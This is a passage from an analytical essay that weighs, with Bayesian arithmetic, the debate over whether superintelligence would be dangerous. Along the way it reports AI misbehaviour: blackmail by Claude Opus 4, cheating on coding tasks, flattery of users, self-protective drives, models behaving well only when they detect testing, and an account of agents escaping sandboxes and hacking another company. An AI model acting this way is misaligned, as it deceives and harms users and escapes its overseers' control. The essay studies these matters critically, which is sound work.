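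The overall risk has gone up, and that matters for deciding how much to spend on preventing it. But the evidence hasn't made superintelligence itself look more dangerous. The reassuring combination gained 14 points and the alarming one gained 6, so an optimist could cite the same results as support.

How strongly the evidence supports "F and D" depends on how we measure support. The probabilities of F and of "F and D" have both risen by a factor of 9/7, but the likelihood ratio is about 3.9 for F and only 1.4 for "F and D". Hawthorne and Fitelson show that the likelihood ratio is always lower for the combination than for F alone, unless F guarantees D. Whichever measure we choose, D does not become more probable given F.

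The calculation assumes that the evidence is irrelevant to D, but it may be relevant, because the way people reach general AI could affect how dangerous it is. If the evidence since 2020 was twice as likely in a world where superintelligence is dangerous as in one where it is safe, D given F rises from 0.30 to 0.46, and "F and D" rises to 0.42. If it was half as likely, D given F falls to 0.18 and "F and D" to 0.16. The overall risk would then be lower than the initial 0.21, even though superintelligence had become more likely. The effect on overall risk therefore depends on whether language models are also direct evidence about danger.

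### The charge that nothing could refute the danger claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the case for D has almost no evidence behind it. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They open by saying that their critics think this will destroy the world. They are responding to a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods would give a superintelligence preferences very unlike ours, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

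Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory implies about the weaker systems that people can already study. They admit that demanding a murderous superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it implies nothing about these weaker systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and have answered each new result by saying their theory was compatible with it all along.

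Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix to their book, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour. Examples include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, another Claude model cheating on programming tasks, and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They say we should expect this if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits "human drives" better.

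In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about what goes on inside it, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object to this argument, replying that one could dismiss anybody's kindness this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

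The comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, and very few poison their colleagues, but we have no such record for superintelligences. Another difference is that nobody trained the colleague to hand out cookies.

One can also consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for D and good behaviour as weak evidence against it. Suppose a chatbot would pass some test of its behaviour 95 percent of the time if D is true and 99 percent of the time if D is false. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 99, or about 0.96, and lowers the probability of D from 30 percent to 29 percent. A failure has a ratio of 5 ÷ 1, or 5, and raises it from 30 percent to 68 percent.

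These invented numbers also show that Yudkowsky and Soares need to assume a harmless system would hardly ever fail. If chatbots blackmail people because they have read about blackmailers, harmless ones might fail as often as dangerous ones, and the ratio would drop to 1. The six cases therefore count against the view that AI would be easy to make nice, but not against the view that it would copy human faults. Twenty independent passes would together lower D from 30 percent to about 16 percent. But they would not be independent if the system behaved well only because it could tell that people were testing it.

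A related dispute concerns human values. Some critics say that early writers expected AI to misunderstand what people want by taking requests too literally, and that language models have refuted this by judging quite well what people would approve of. Yudkowsky's side answers that it always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and doubted only that developers could make it care about them. Early writers did dwell on how hard it would be to write down everything people value, and a model that judges most ordinary cases correctly makes that problem easier. But a con artist also understands what his victims value, so a system's understanding of human values doesn't settle what it will try to do.

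Barnett and colleagues also attack the book's main analogy, which compares training to evolution. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the motives of a trained AI are just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns. Training adjusts every connection in the network, so it should work more like raising a child, whose moral views we can often predict from the surrounding culture.

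Readers of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum found this unconvincing. One pointed out that developers choose a score to improve and a rule for improving it, both short enough to fit in a genome, and then see what works, rather than choosing each adjustment themselves. That is a good answer to the claim about fine control, but a weaker one to the comparison with children, because developers also choose what the network learns from.

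Another reader wrote that an argument from logic doesn't need experiments, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. This is a fair reason not to expect much evidence yet. But the argument's premises are about how training shapes a network, and people can test at least some of them on existing networks.

The record since 2020 bears most on the disagreement about trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will have only one try, because safety methods developed while AI is weak will have to work on the first AI strong enough to defeat everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI is like Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world. AI has so far improved in many steps at several competing companies, which favours Barnett and colleagues because it gives people more chances to notice and correct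 mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about captive dragons, which roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grew. The reply works only if AI systems would hide their intentions until they were strong enough to act on them, and we can't tell from gradual progress whether they would.

### Testable against whom?

The best reply to the charge of unfalsifiability predates the essay. It appeared in the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a forum post proposing that AI companies make public, testable claims about their ability to control AI. The commenter 1a3orn suggested that people worried about AI should make surprising predictions of their own, and said they had mostly failed to. Another commenter answered, "You act like we haven't done that already?"

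The second commenter was evidently Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. The commenter mentions publishing a scenario forecast two years earlier, and Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* dates Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like" to August 2021. So he was probably writing in 2023 and addressing 1a3orn, not Barnett and colleagues, though his argument applies to them as well.

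He listed claims that people worried about AI had made about a decade earlier, when many disagreed. They had said that general AI would arrive within our lifetimes, and that it would be a single system that acts on its own, not a passive tool or a collection of separate services. They had also said that companies and countries would race to build it and neglect safety.

His main point was that "falsifiability is relative". He compared the dispute to one about a dog in a burning room. Some people say the fire will spread and kill the dog. If others say it will go out by itself, they can settle the matter by watching. But if the others agree that it will spread and think the dog will somehow survive, both sides expect to see the same things until near the end, so they can't test their views against each other before then.

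This agrees with Musgrave's idea that evidence is novel for a theory when its best rival doesn't imply it. The worried side made risky predictions that succeeded, and those successes favor it over people who said machines would never hold a conversation, but do not favor it over optimists who also expected general AI. In the table above, the odds between "F and D" and "F and not D" are likewise three to seven both before and after the evidence. Barnett and colleagues founded a company to automate work, so they hardly expected AI to fail.

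Kokotajlo concluded that the charge applies equally to both sides, since the optimists' forecast of a safe outcome makes no distinctive predictions either. This is mostly right, but a catastrophe would refute the optimists immediately, whereas each safe year counts only a little against the pessimists, who can say that AI isn't strong enough yet.

1a3orn had a better objection, which was about confidence. Somebody who foresees an asteroid strike can say where in the sky to look for it beforehand. If insight into the nature of intelligence lets a person put the chance of doom above 99 percent, the same insight ought to yield some firm predictions about AI before then. To move D given F from 30 percent to 99 takes a combined likelihood ratio of

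99 ÷ (0.3 / 0.7) = 231.

If the optimists expected the same evidence, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the required ratio of 231 has to come from theoretical argument or other evidence. People who put the risk at 5 or 10 percent need a much smaller ratio. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore a serious problem for Yudkowsky's confidence but a small one for Carlsmith's.

A third commenter said that Moravec and Kurzweil had made most of the successful forecasts on the list in the 1990s. Kokotajlo agreed that they deserved even more credit than Yudkowsky, and withdrew a remark in which he had counted himself among the early forecasters.

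### The argument from track record

Even if evidence about ability doesn't support D directly, it might support D indirectly by giving us reason to trust the people who believe it. We often trust experts on matters we can't check because they have been right on matters we can. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) uses his own mistake to make this argument. In 2015 he was a journalist covering effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and went to a conference where many people were talking about AI. He wrote that he worried a speculative technology was distracting them from the world's poorest people. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

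Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would have been preparing for it. He concluded that these groups predict less well than he had thought, and that he should trust the people who were expecting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more". The people he met in 2015 disagreed about the dangers, and still do, but he says they shared an openness to the idea that AI might change almost everything. He now listens to their forecasts without necessarily believing them, and remains very sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year.

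We can see how far this kind of trust should stretch by putting in some invented numbers. Suppose one writer in five has sound judgement about AI in general. Such a writer has an 80 percent chance of being right about its abilities and an 80 percent chance of being right about its dangers. The others have chances of 30 percent and 50 percent. Before we know anybody's record, a writer's chance of being right about danger is

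0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 56 percent.

Now take a writer who was right about ability. The chance that this person has sound judgement has doubled, from 20 percent to

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40 percent,

so the chance of being right about danger is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62 percent. The record helps, but by six points. It would help more if judging ability and judging danger took the same skill. They seem to differ quite a lot, since one can forecast ability by extending trends in computing, and there is no comparable trend for catastrophe.

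A bigger difficulty is that the people who were right about AI's abilities disagree about its dangers. Moravec thought of intelligent robots as humanity's heirs, and Kurzweil looks forward to merging with AI. If early accuracy is a reason to trust someone about what happens next, we should trust them more than Yudkowsky, and they are much more optimistic. Looking to the most accurate forecasters doesn't seem to settle the disagreement, because in the 2022 tournament there was no significant link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

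Another reason for caution is that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true (Garfinkel 2022, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*). Pioneers get attached to their theories, and people can be early because they are too confident before the evidence is in. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's record shows a bias towards dramatic predictions, such as his early one about nanotechnology. He concedes that he picked his examples without checking whether they were typical, and that his post didn't really establish how much people should defer to Yudkowsky.

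One critic of Garfinkel's post replied that anyone who works on a new subject will have a mixed record, while people who never say anything original avoid embarrassing mistakes. The critic thought we should defer to original thinkers mainly on which ideas to take seriously, and much less on how probable those ideas are. Garfinkel answered that his readers already took the risk seriously and now needed to know whether its probability was 5 percent or 99 percent. Both points seem right to me. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments about danger, but not to adopt his estimate of its probability.

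Even the forecasting record is hard to establish. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* compares some AI forecasters to a financial pundit who always says a recession may be coming, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Few early forecasts about AI had clear terms and probabilities, and the forecasts about catastrophe haven't resolved.

In the summer of 2026 a member of the AI safety community tried to grade some of its early writing by asking Claude how prescient each document was. The assessments deserve little weight because an AI wrote them and the poster said that nobody had vetted them. The poster had also taken part in one of the conversations under review, along with Amodei, whose company makes Claude. Claude judged both Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and Bostrom's 2014 book mostly right about the problem and mostly wrong about the technology.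 It judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient person in the conversation. The errors about the technology are easy to confirm. It is harder to confirm that the two works were right about the problem, because optimists and pessimists disagree about whether AI really has it.

Claude also assessed a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which is more useful here because it predicted how AI would behave. Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, since both help with most goals. Claude found that some of these drives had now appeared, in systems unlike the ones he had imagined. The poster was responding to a case in which, by their account, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of the isolated environments they were instructed to stay in, taken over parts of the company's infrastructure,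 reached the internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

This is evidence about danger itself, so the tacking problem doesn't apply to it. An optimist who expected AI to become steadily easier to control should have been more surprised by it than a reader of Omohundro. If the reader thought such an incident twice as likely as the optimist did, it would raise the probability of D given F from 0.30 to 0.46, as in the earlier example. That may be too large an increase, because, as another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out, researchers knew long ago that machines pursue rewards in unwanted ways. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point. An optimist who knew this history could have expected agents to break rules in pursuit of a task and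 still have thought that developers would catch them and fix the problem.
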